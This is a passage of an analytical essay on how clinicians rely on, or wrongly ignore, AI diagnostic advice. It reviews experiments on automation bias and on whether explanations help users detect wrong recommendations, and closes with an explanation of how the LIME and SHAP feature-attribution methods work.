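In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment on this question with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays, each shown with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had produced them. Radiologists rated the suggestions lower when they thought they came from an AI, but the stated source did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses.

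About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others got both cases right. Two cases per person are weak evidence that anyone is susceptible to wrong advice, and some participants might have made the same mistakes without advice. Still, individuals differed widely, which is a problem for any rule that relies on doctors to catch errors.

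Experience helps users notice wrong advice, but not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have seen how much the less experienced radiologists depended on the suggestions.

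Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice still misleads physicians who have been trained in the weaknesses of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their randomised trial, conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

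NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* compares participants who received error-free recommendations with participants whose recommendations included errors. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used them. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the error-free group and 73.3% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

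Since half of the advice in the second group was sound, the damage in the three cases with errors was probably greater than these averages suggest. Twenty hours of training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect the physicians from its errors. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so we don't know whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

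### When the outcomes contradict the advice

A doctor who misses an error in one case might still notice a pattern over many. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They asked physicians, recruited through an online survey platform, to treat an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. An AI system had supposedly classified each patient as highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug. The classification was worthless because patients in both groups responded identically.

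Each doctor saw 60 patients in random order, 30 with each label. For every patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well for "highly sensitive" and "lowly sensitive" patients. In both groups, 70% recovered with it and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50, the difference between the two. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. On average, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The second rating was about right, but the "lowly sensitive" patients still went without an effective drug much more often.

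In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect. Among both the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and the others, 70% recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They accepted the false classification and also came to believe that the drug worked.

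The doctors saw the outcome for every patient, but they may have missed the mistake partly because their own decisions shaped what they saw. On average, a doctor in the second experiment treated 23 or 24 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the others. With a recovery rate of 70% in both groups, about 16 treated patients would have recovered in the first group and 8 in the second. A doctor who counted recoveries would have thought that the label was correct. To find the mistake, she had to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, and she had left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Doctors in this experiment who gave more doses to a group also tended to rate the drug higher for that group, which fits this explanation, although Vinas and colleagues note that their design can't prove it.

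The first experiment also tested whether doctors who trusted the AI more would follow it more. On average, the doctors rated the reliability of its classification at 3.65 out of 5, but neither a doctor's rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

It was reasonable for the doctors to believe the label at first. They knew nothing else about the patients, and the researchers had not told them whether anyone had validated the system. The researchers think the doctors probably assumed someone had, and might have paid more attention to the outcomes if warned that the system was experimental. A real doctor would also have a medical history, test results and some knowledge of the disease. The experiments therefore tested learning from outcomes alone, and they don't show how often doctors follow wrong classifications in practice. But the doctors' mistake is hard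 to explain as bad luck with a small sample, because chance would not push the average rating of a useless drug to 68.

### Ignoring the advice

If people who follow wrong advice too readily become sceptical of everything a system produces, they will reject good advice as well as bad.

In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six descriptions each of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physicians estimated the probability of infection and then saw a positive or negative result. The researchers told some physicians that the result was the prediction of a clinically approved AI tool, and told others that it came from a urine dipstick test, which doctors use routinely. They said both had a sensitivity of 80% (the share of infected patients who test positive) and a specificity of 60% (the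 share of uninfected patients who test negative).

Since the accuracy was the same, the physicians should have changed their estimates equally. They changed them by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. Of those who saw the AI tool, 34% barely changed their estimates in most of the cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. Before the experiment, the physicians had on average put the dipstick's accuracy slightly below the figures they later received, so they had not overestimated it.

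The physicians who did use the AI tool often misread it. With these accuracy figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative result divides them by three. A doctor who starts with a 50% probability of infection should raise it to 67% after a positive result or lower it to 25% after a negative one. The physicians accounted for this difference when using the dipstick, but they treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative. As a result, they were 15 percentage points less likely to stop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training had taught the physicians how to interpret the familiar test ("leukocytes rule out"), and that the accuracy figures alone could not replace that training.

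In a second stage, the physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some of them learned that the tool had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result was not new evidence. They changed their estimates about as much as physicians who believed that the two results were independent. A doctor who checks AI advice against a test the AI has already used may therefore count the same evidence twice and think she has confirmed the advice.

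These patients were hypothetical and had no true diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether anyone caught an error. Physicians who said they were sceptical or complained about a lack of transparency were more likely to ignore the tool, but distrust is different from good judgment. A physician who always ignores the tool would reject its wrong advice but also any advice that could have corrected her, like the person in the table who never switches.

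### What the child-welfare screeners could see

Participants in experiments know that carelessness will not harm a patient, so they may check less than they would at work. Some evidence comes from real consultations, where the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classification algorithm could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the trial did not test how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

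A better test came from a child-protection hotline, where staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Their tool displayed a risk score for each report, and some of the scores were incorrect estimates of risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the tool changed the staff's decisions. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

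*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, attributes the screeners' better performance compared with the physicians to the information they had. The tool had miscalculated some inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services, but the screeners could look up the correct information in their data systems. For example, if a family had four earlier reports and the tool counted none, a screener who saw those reports could tell that the score was too low without understanding how the tool calculates risk.

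The physicians who treated Lyndsay syndrome had no patient records and no knowledge of the disease, only a label and a series of outcomes. The radiologists were better placed because they had the image, but they had to interpret it, and the suggestion could affect what they thought they saw. By contrast, seeing a risk score does not change a count of earlier reports.

The hotline study is limited evidence that humans can supervise such tools. It compared how often screeners followed correct and incorrect scores, which shows that they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not that they caught most of the errors. The errors described in the summary were also all in the tool's inputs. If the tool had used the correct history but given it too much weight, screeners could not have found the mistake in the record and would have had to rely on their own sense of how dangerous such a history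 is.

### Knowledge, time and feedback

The screeners' advantage was independent knowledge, meaning information or skill that does not come from the system. Such knowledge seems almost necessary for noticing an error in a single case, because a user without it has no grounds for disagreeing. But it isn't sufficient, since wrong recommendations still lowered the scores of the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had the full case descriptions, their medical education and other reference material.

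Users also need time to apply what they know. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments gave one group more time than another. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice was more convincing when doctors had to do extra work to see the error, such as magnifying the X-ray or adjusting its contrast. A doctor who is short of time is more likely to skip such steps. The FDA makes a similar assumption when it excludes urgent decisions from its exemption. According to Raees and Papangelis, people also weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right, and they rely less on wrong advice when they have more to lose from a mistake.

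The third condition is feedback on outcomes. Without it, users can't learn when a system tends to fail. In much of medicine, this feedback comes late or never. A urine culture takes two to four days, by which time the doctor has chosen a treatment. An emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient after discharge. Even when the outcome is known, it is weak evidence of whether a single estimate was good. If Mrs Hall recovers without trouble, 34% may still have been a good estimate of her risk of getting much worse.

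Treatment can also hide whether an alarm was right. Suppose a sepsis alarm goes off for 100 patients, the staff give all of them antibiotics, and ten develop sepsis anyway. Perhaps 40 would have developed it without treatment, and the antibiotics prevented 30 cases. Or perhaps only those ten were ever in danger, the antibiotics didn't help them, and the other 90 alarms were false. In both cases the staff see 90 patients stay well after an alarm and treatment, so they may well conclude that the alarm is excellent.

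If the alarm stays silent and a patient develops sepsis, somebody will probably notice, so staff can learn about missed cases while remaining unaware of many false alarms. A lender has the opposite problem, because it learns which borrowers fail to repay but never learns how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

More experience with the system doesn't fix users' failure to notice wrong advice, because they still don't see what would have happened if they had decided differently. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues could have found out by leaving more of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, but a doctor on a ward can't do that with a patient she believes is developing sepsis.

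## Do explanations help users tell right advice from wrong?

An explanation improves a user's judgement only if it widens the gap between how often she accepts right advice and how often she accepts wrong advice. Suppose a doctor accepts 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. When the system adds explanations, she accepts 80% and 50%. She follows the system more, but the gap is still 30 points, so she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the new figures were 80% and 30%, the explanations would have improved her judgement.

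The first explanation would still raise her average accuracy if most of the advice is right. Out of 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right, she would accept eight more of the right ones and two more of the wrong ones, a net gain of six correct decisions. This would look like a success in a trial that reports only average accuracy. To find out whether an explanation helps people judge advice, researchers have to include wrong advice and report separately how the explanation affects acceptance of right and wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, similarly states that an explanation is useful in practice only when it helps people understand when to accept, question or disregard a recommendation.

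Most research has measured whether explanations increase trust, which is easier than measuring whether they help users tell right advice from wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, 24 of which reported that explanations increased it. Only six studies measured safety, with two positive results and two negative. Another review, *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, covers 20 studies, none of which examined whether explanations influenced clinical decisions. An early skin cancer experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave dermatologists written reasons and marked regions of the image. Both their trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses rose, which is desirable when the system is right but not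 when it is wrong.

### Explained advice for medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025). They gave 15 questions to each of 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years in Wuhan, China, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each question described a patient and offered five drugs, one of them correct. The student divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. Students earned more the closer their points came to the correct answer.

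The researchers randomly assigned the students to four versions of the advice. It came with or without an explanation, and it either named a single drug or gave two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. ChatGPT-4o was right on 73% of the questions. The students had averaged 62% on similar questions without help.

"Accuracy" in this experiment is the final probability that a student assigned to the correct drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong.

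The results look different once we separate students by their first answer. The table shows the probability they finally gave to the correct drug.

| Student's first choice | Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The top two rows cover the cases where the student and the advice disagreed, which are the cases that measures of reliance depend on. In both rows, the explanation moved students about 14 points towards the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so by the test above it didn't improve their judgement. Average accuracy rose because more students were wrong and received right advice than were right and received wrong advice.

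Khanna and colleagues go further and conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. They measured how far each student's answer moved between the first and second attempts, on a scale from 0 to about 1.4. Explanations increased this movement by 0.084 when the advice was wrong but by only 0.030 when it was right. However, students who already favour the recommended drug can't move much closer to it, and this probably happens more often when the advice is right.

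Another of their measures suggests a smaller effect. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate how accurate a student would have to think the AI was for her change of mind to be justified. With explanations, this implied accuracy rose from 83.9% to 88.2% when the advice was right, and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. The two increases are nearly the same, so it's safer to conclude that explanations gave the advice more influence, while students told right advice from wrong about as well as before.

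The explanations also made students more certain when the advice was wrong. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by summing the squares of the probabilities each student assigned to the drugs. The score is 0.2 for a student who thinks every drug equally likely and 1 for a student who assigns all the probability to one. With wrong advice, the average rose from 0.840 to 0.886. A doctor who feels more certain is less likely to ask a colleague.

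### Why the reasons persuade either way

A language model writes reasons for whichever drug it has recommended. One question concerned a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack, LDL cholesterol slightly above target, and very high triglycerides (another blood fat). ChatGPT-4o gave 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. Its explanation correctly repeated his test results, described what each drug does, and added that patients at very high risk should have a statin such as atorvastatin first. The recommendation depends on whether that rule still applies when triglycerides are this high. A student who doesn't know can confirm every test result in the explanation and still not know whether the recommendation is right.

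Khanna and colleagues describe the effect with a modified version of Bayes' theorem. Suppose a student gives the recommended drug a 30% chance of being right and the other four drugs 70% between them. The AI is right 73% of the time, and the model assumes that its errors are split evenly among the other four drugs, 6.75% each. The odds in favour of the recommended drug are then (0.30 × 0.73) to (0.70 × 0.0675), about 4.6 to 1, so she should raise her estimate to 82%.

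An explanation multiplies the first of these two products by a weight, exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway this student. If the weight is 2, the odds double to 9.3 to 1 and her estimate rises to 90%. The weight is the same whether or not the drug is correct.

This assumes that explanations for wrong advice seem as good, on average, as explanations for right advice. The students' behaviour is consistent with that, but it need not hold for every reader. A specialist who knew that the rule about statins had an exception would find the explanation worse in exactly the cases where the exception mattered.

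When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points if the AI gave probabilities and by 3.1 points if it named a single drug. The 3.1-point loss was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a probability such as 70% leaves readers in doubt, and that a persuasive explanation then removes the doubt. Each figure has a standard error of more than two points, so the difference between the formats may be partly due to chance.

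This doesn't justify hiding the probabilities either. Students who received wrong advice with an explanation gave the correct drug 11.6% when they saw probabilities, against 7.3% when they saw a single recommendation. The explanation removed much of the protection the probabilities had provided, but not all of it.

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which the format of the explanation made a difference for radiologists too. Their diagnostic accuracy improved most when the language model set out its reasoning step by step. When it presented a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could account for the findings, they were at greater risk of following wrong advice. A list of alternatives may give the impression that somebody has already considered the objections. The same thing may have happened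 in Wuhan, where the probability format also named an alternative.

### Weighing the gains against the errors

The value of explanations in the Wuhan experiment depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of mistake is. With 73% of the advice right, the average gain is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. If all mistakes were equally serious and the 6.3-point gain and 4.9-point loss stayed fixed, explanations would do more good than harm as long as the AI was right more than 44% of the time.

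Some mistakes do more harm than others. An explanation might persuade a student to replace a slightly less effective drug in one case, and to give a drug that damages the patient's kidneys in another. The gains total 0.73 × 6.3 = 4.6 points and the losses 0.27 × 4.9 = 1.3 points. The net effect is therefore negative when an error caused by wrong advice does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a correction prevents. The threshold is about 5.8 times when the AI names a single drug and 2.5 times when it gives probabilities.

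The same calculation makes explanations look better as systems improve. At 95% accuracy, the threshold would be about 24, but only because users would face fewer errors. They would be no better at noticing them. The two effects are also unlikely to stay fixed. People who have seen a system be right 19 times out of 20 may well check its advice less closely, and Khanna and colleagues expect better language models to write more persuasive explanations for wrong advice as well as right advice.

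They propose showing explanations selectively, either only when the AI's confidence is above its 85th percentile or only to less competent users. The second idea comes from an exploratory analysis of the students. Those who were competent but unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from explanations when the advice was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. If the advice was right 73% of the time, they would have been about 0.7 points better off without explanations. Students who were less competent but overconfident gained 9.9 points when the advice was right and lost about a quarter as much when it was wrong.

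The first option works only if the AI is right more often when it is more confident, and someone would have to verify this for each system. Users would also learn to read a missing explanation as a sign of doubt. That might be useful, but a plain warning would serve the same purpose. The second option withholds reasons from the people most able to spot errors in them, and the system would need a measure of how competent each user is at each kind of case.

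Khanna and colleagues compare these options with a policy of explaining everything. They attribute that policy to the EU's AI Act, although Article 13 doesn't clearly require it.

Their dollar estimates deserve little weight. They value explanations for everyone at $1.82 billion a year and the competence-based option at $2.59 billion, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year worldwide and a cost of $11,000 per diagnostic error. But on those assumptions, a gain of 3.3 percentage points would mean 16.5 million fewer errors, worth about $180 billion, or about 100 times their figure. They don't explain the difference in their introduction. Exam questions answered by students at one medical school are also a poor basis for estimating worldwide costs.

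### Skin images, lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of explanation and several kinds of user. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma (a cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI was right about ten of the 12. Each participant saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images that had the predicted diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model.

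The table shows how many percentage points the participants' accuracy changed after they saw the AI's output.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so lower accuracy with wrong advice means that people accepted it more often. Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons increased acceptance of right advice by 4.8 points and of wrong advice by 6.5. They still had the best overall result because five out of six predictions were right. By the same arithmetic as for the students, the reasons would do net harm if a mistake they caused was more than about 3.7 times as bad as a correction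 was good. That is easy to imagine for melanoma, where one kind of mistake is an unnecessary visit to a doctor and the other is an untreated cancer.

The size of the extra harm is uncertain. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimate that wrong advice lowered people's performance by 4.8 points more when it came with written reasons than when they saw only the prediction (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

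The reasons rarely described anything that wasn't in the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual-looking but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the reason given was that one half didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat asymmetrical. A lay person could see that the description fitted the photograph and take this as confirmation of the diagnosis. She would need to have seen many harmless moles to know how often they are asymmetrical.

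Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, lay people did better with written reasons than with heat maps or similar images, most clearly when the dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. The lay people were evidently responding to something other than the quality of the reasons.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Ten showed one of four main skin conditions, and the other two showed conditions from a pool of 30 common ones. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right on about 79% of the images, and its advice raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Its wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy with any of the four displays, and Xu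 and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors.

The numbers do not support so strong a conclusion. If the physicians were right about 11.5% of the images without help, their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, however readily they followed wrong advice. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would not have changed the measured accuracy, but she might well have become more confident in the wrong diagnosis or chosen a more harmful treatment.

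Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and compared how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on images where the AI was right. After adjustment, the proportion was about 7 percentage points higher among students, which suggests that experience makes people less deferential. But the definition also covers someone who ignores the AI's wrong answer and writes a different wrong answer, so people who know less dermatology are more likely to get the label, whatever they think of the AI.

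*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same results for lay people, rounded to a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but TechFeed, a Japanese news site that credits the study to the wrong researchers, claims that written reasons harmed the physicians' results.

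The preprint's results partly explain the disagreement. Compared with working without AI, physicians gained 17.7 points with written reasons and about 8 points more than that with the prediction alone. Written reasons were the least helpful display, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Written reasons may also have helped the physicians judge how sure to be of their diagnoses. With them, the correlation between a physician's confidence and her accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is important in primary care, because a doctor whose confidence follows her accuracy knows when to refer a patient to a specialist. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The evidence that explanations misled beginners is fairly good. They helped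 experts with confidence rather than accuracy, since experts' diagnoses improved at least as much without explanations.

### Seeing the advice first

In both skin experiments, some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and others saw the output from the start. To keep the effort equal, the second group then reconsidered each photograph with the output hidden.

More people were deferential when they saw the AI's advice first. Among lay people, the proportion rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in those who saw written reasons. Columbia DBMI says the effect was visible in both groups and recommends that clinicians form their own view first. However, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group, and the measure of deference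 has the weakness described above.

By contrast, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, whose abstract Fitton quotes on a health forum, found that clinicians benefited more from AI when they looked at the case and the output together than when they judged the case first. Both results can be true. People who see the output immediately may follow it more. If the AI is more accurate than they are, this would raise their average performance but make them worse at catching its mistakes. A hospital would have to decide which matters more, based on how good the AI is and how harmful its mistakes are.

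### Annotated brain scans

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a trial in which doctors looked for bleeding inside the skull. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, recruited 125 participants from ten countries. Each reviewed the same 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which covers the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that 50 participants were radiologists, 75 were other physicians or trainees, and the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

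Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A doctor who would diagnose about 80% of scans correctly alone would get about 88% right with this advice. The gains were largest on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Participants were also more confident, and they rated annotated advice as more useful than the prediction alone.

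This benefits patients whose bleeding a doctor would otherwise have missed, but the figure of 1.84 doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the annotations. Correct advice usually helps even without an explanation, so the relevant comparison is with the prediction alone. The trial included that condition, and the 2024 abstract reports that annotations reduced under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. The test also depends on how annotations affected the acceptance of wrong advice, but the odds ratio covers only correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), an experiment by some of the same researchers, also specifies correct advice in its title.

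The brain-scan trial also found that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. This is partly because right advice was four times as common as wrong advice. Suppose a doctor sees 40 scans with right advice and 10 with wrong advice. If she rejects 10% of the right advice and accepts 30% of the wrong advice, she makes four mistakes from under-reliance and three from over-reliance, even though she is three times as likely to make a mistake when the advice is wrong.

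However, users often rely too little on advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which over 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, using tests such as knee MRI scans, heart traces and endoscopy, and then saw AI advice. The advice improved accuracy by only two points on average, and wrongly ignoring it was more common and did more harm than wrongly following it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

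An explanation that makes doctors follow an accurate system more often can save lives if the main problem is that they ignore it. But because it increases their reliance on wrong advice as well as right, the hospital should also expect them to follow more of the system's errors. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch those errors therefore can't count the explanation as a safeguard.

### Something the user can check

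An explanation helps users tell right advice from wrong only if it looks less convincing to them when the advice is wrong. Suppose 73% of a system's recommendations are right, and a doctor finds its explanations convincing 90% of the time, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. When she finds an explanation convincing, the chance that the recommendation is right is still 73%.

Now suppose that each explanation points to something she can check. She finds a fault in 30% of the explanations for wrong advice and, mistakenly, in 5% of those for right advice. When she finds a fault, the chance that the advice is right falls to 31%, so she should usually reject it. When she finds none, the chance rises to about 79%. She still misses most of the errors, but the explanations improve her judgement.

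An outline on a brain scan may help a radiologist check an AI's report of bleeding. If the AI outlines a bright patch, she can look at it and decide whether it is blood or just a calcium deposit, because the evidence is on the scan rather than in the AI's account of it, and she is trained to read scans. Outlines are less useful when the AI misses a bleed, because there is no outline to check and she has to search the whole scan as she would without the AI.

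The explanations in Wuhan gave students less help in judging the advice. Most of what they could check repeated the patient's details, which were accurate whatever drug the AI recommended. The decisive part was a general rule about treatment, and a student who knew the rule well enough to judge it would often have known the answer already. Lay people who looked at moles could check the description against the photograph but didn't know what harmless moles look like. Similar images also gave them something to compare, but wrong advice still hurt their judgments more with these images than with the prediction alone.

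So an explanation needs to show something that the user has the knowledge to check. The staff at the child-protection hotline could look up a family's history, so an explanation that read "earlier reports: none" would have shown them where the mistake was. A member of the public, who has no access to the records, would have seen the same line as a good reason for a low score.

Expertise alone doesn't determine whether explanations help users tell right advice from wrong, either. In Wuhan, competent students who were unsure of themselves lost the most from wrong advice with explanations, while the physicians in the skin experiment seemed to lose almost nothing. Part of the difference is that the students often started with a right answer they could give up, and the physicians rarely did. But the students also had only written reasons to go on, and someone who knows enough to choose the right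 drug most of the time may still be persuaded by a confidently worded argument for another one. Neither experiment tested experts who would usually be right without help, on a task where the explanation pointed to evidence they could inspect.

Even a radiologist who can inspect the evidence needs the outline to be in the right place. If the AI detected a real bleed near the back of the skull, but the program that drew the outline put it around a harmless patch at the front, she would see no blood there and reject correct advice.

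## How can one check that a feature attribution or heat map describes the model?

A radiologist can tell whether an outline on a scan surrounds blood, but not whether the model relied on that part of the scan. Checking this requires an experiment on the model, like the engineer's changes to Mrs Hall's record. One can easily misread the results without knowing how the software produced the explanation. LIME and SHAP are among the most widely used methods for attributions, and Grad-CAM is a standard method for heat maps.

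### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. For Mrs Hall, it would work like this:

1. The program makes thousands of variants of her record by changing the values at random, so that one has faster breathing and another has lower lactate.
2. It runs the model on every variant and stores the risk estimates.
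3. It gives each variant x′ a weight w(x′), which is larger the more the variant resembles her real record.
4. It looks for a linear formula g that comes close to the model's estimates f. It minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ w(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]², plus a penalty for using many inputs.
5. It reports the coefficients of the formula as the attributions.

One coefficient might mean that each extra breath per minute adds 0.8 points to the estimate. This describes the model only as far as the formula fits it. If the estimate jumps when the time of a blood test passes midnight, a straight line will describe the jump badly. Many of the variants are also records no real patient would have. For images, LIME usually works with patches of the picture instead of single numbers.

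### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Imagine revealing a patient's inputs one at a time. Before the first one, the best available figure is the model's average output, and after the last one it is the output for this patient. Each input gets credit for the change that occurs when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders:

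φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, and d is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs without i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The last bracket is the change in v, the expected output, when i is added to S. The credits add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output.

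With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several methods, including KernelSHAP, which uses a weighted linear regression. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP can calculate exact values quickly.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software needs a rule for filling the gaps. The conditional version fills them in from patients who share the known values, while the interventional version uses all patients.

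The choice can change the explanation completely. In an invented hospital, every patient with diabetes takes insulin and nobody else does. A model receives two inputs, x1 for diabetes and x2 for insulin treatment. It outputs x1 and ignores x2, but the two are always equal in the data. Both are 1 for half of all patients and 0 for the rest, so the average output is 0.5. For a patient with diabetes, the output is 1, and the explanation has to divide the difference of 0.5 between the two inputs.

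| Inputs revealed | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, x1 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, because the answer can already be inferred from x2. Its average credit is therefore 0.25, and the same calculation gives x2 0.25. In the interventional version, x1 adds 0.5 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

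The conditional version measures how much knowing an input helps predict the output, while the interventional version measures how much the output changes if someone sets that input and leaves the others alone.

A clinician who saw "diabetes 0.25, insulin 0.25" would probably conclude that the model uses the insulin entry. If she found that entry was wrong, she would discount half of the increase, although correcting it would not change the output. She might also think the output is based on two pieces of evidence when the model uses only one.

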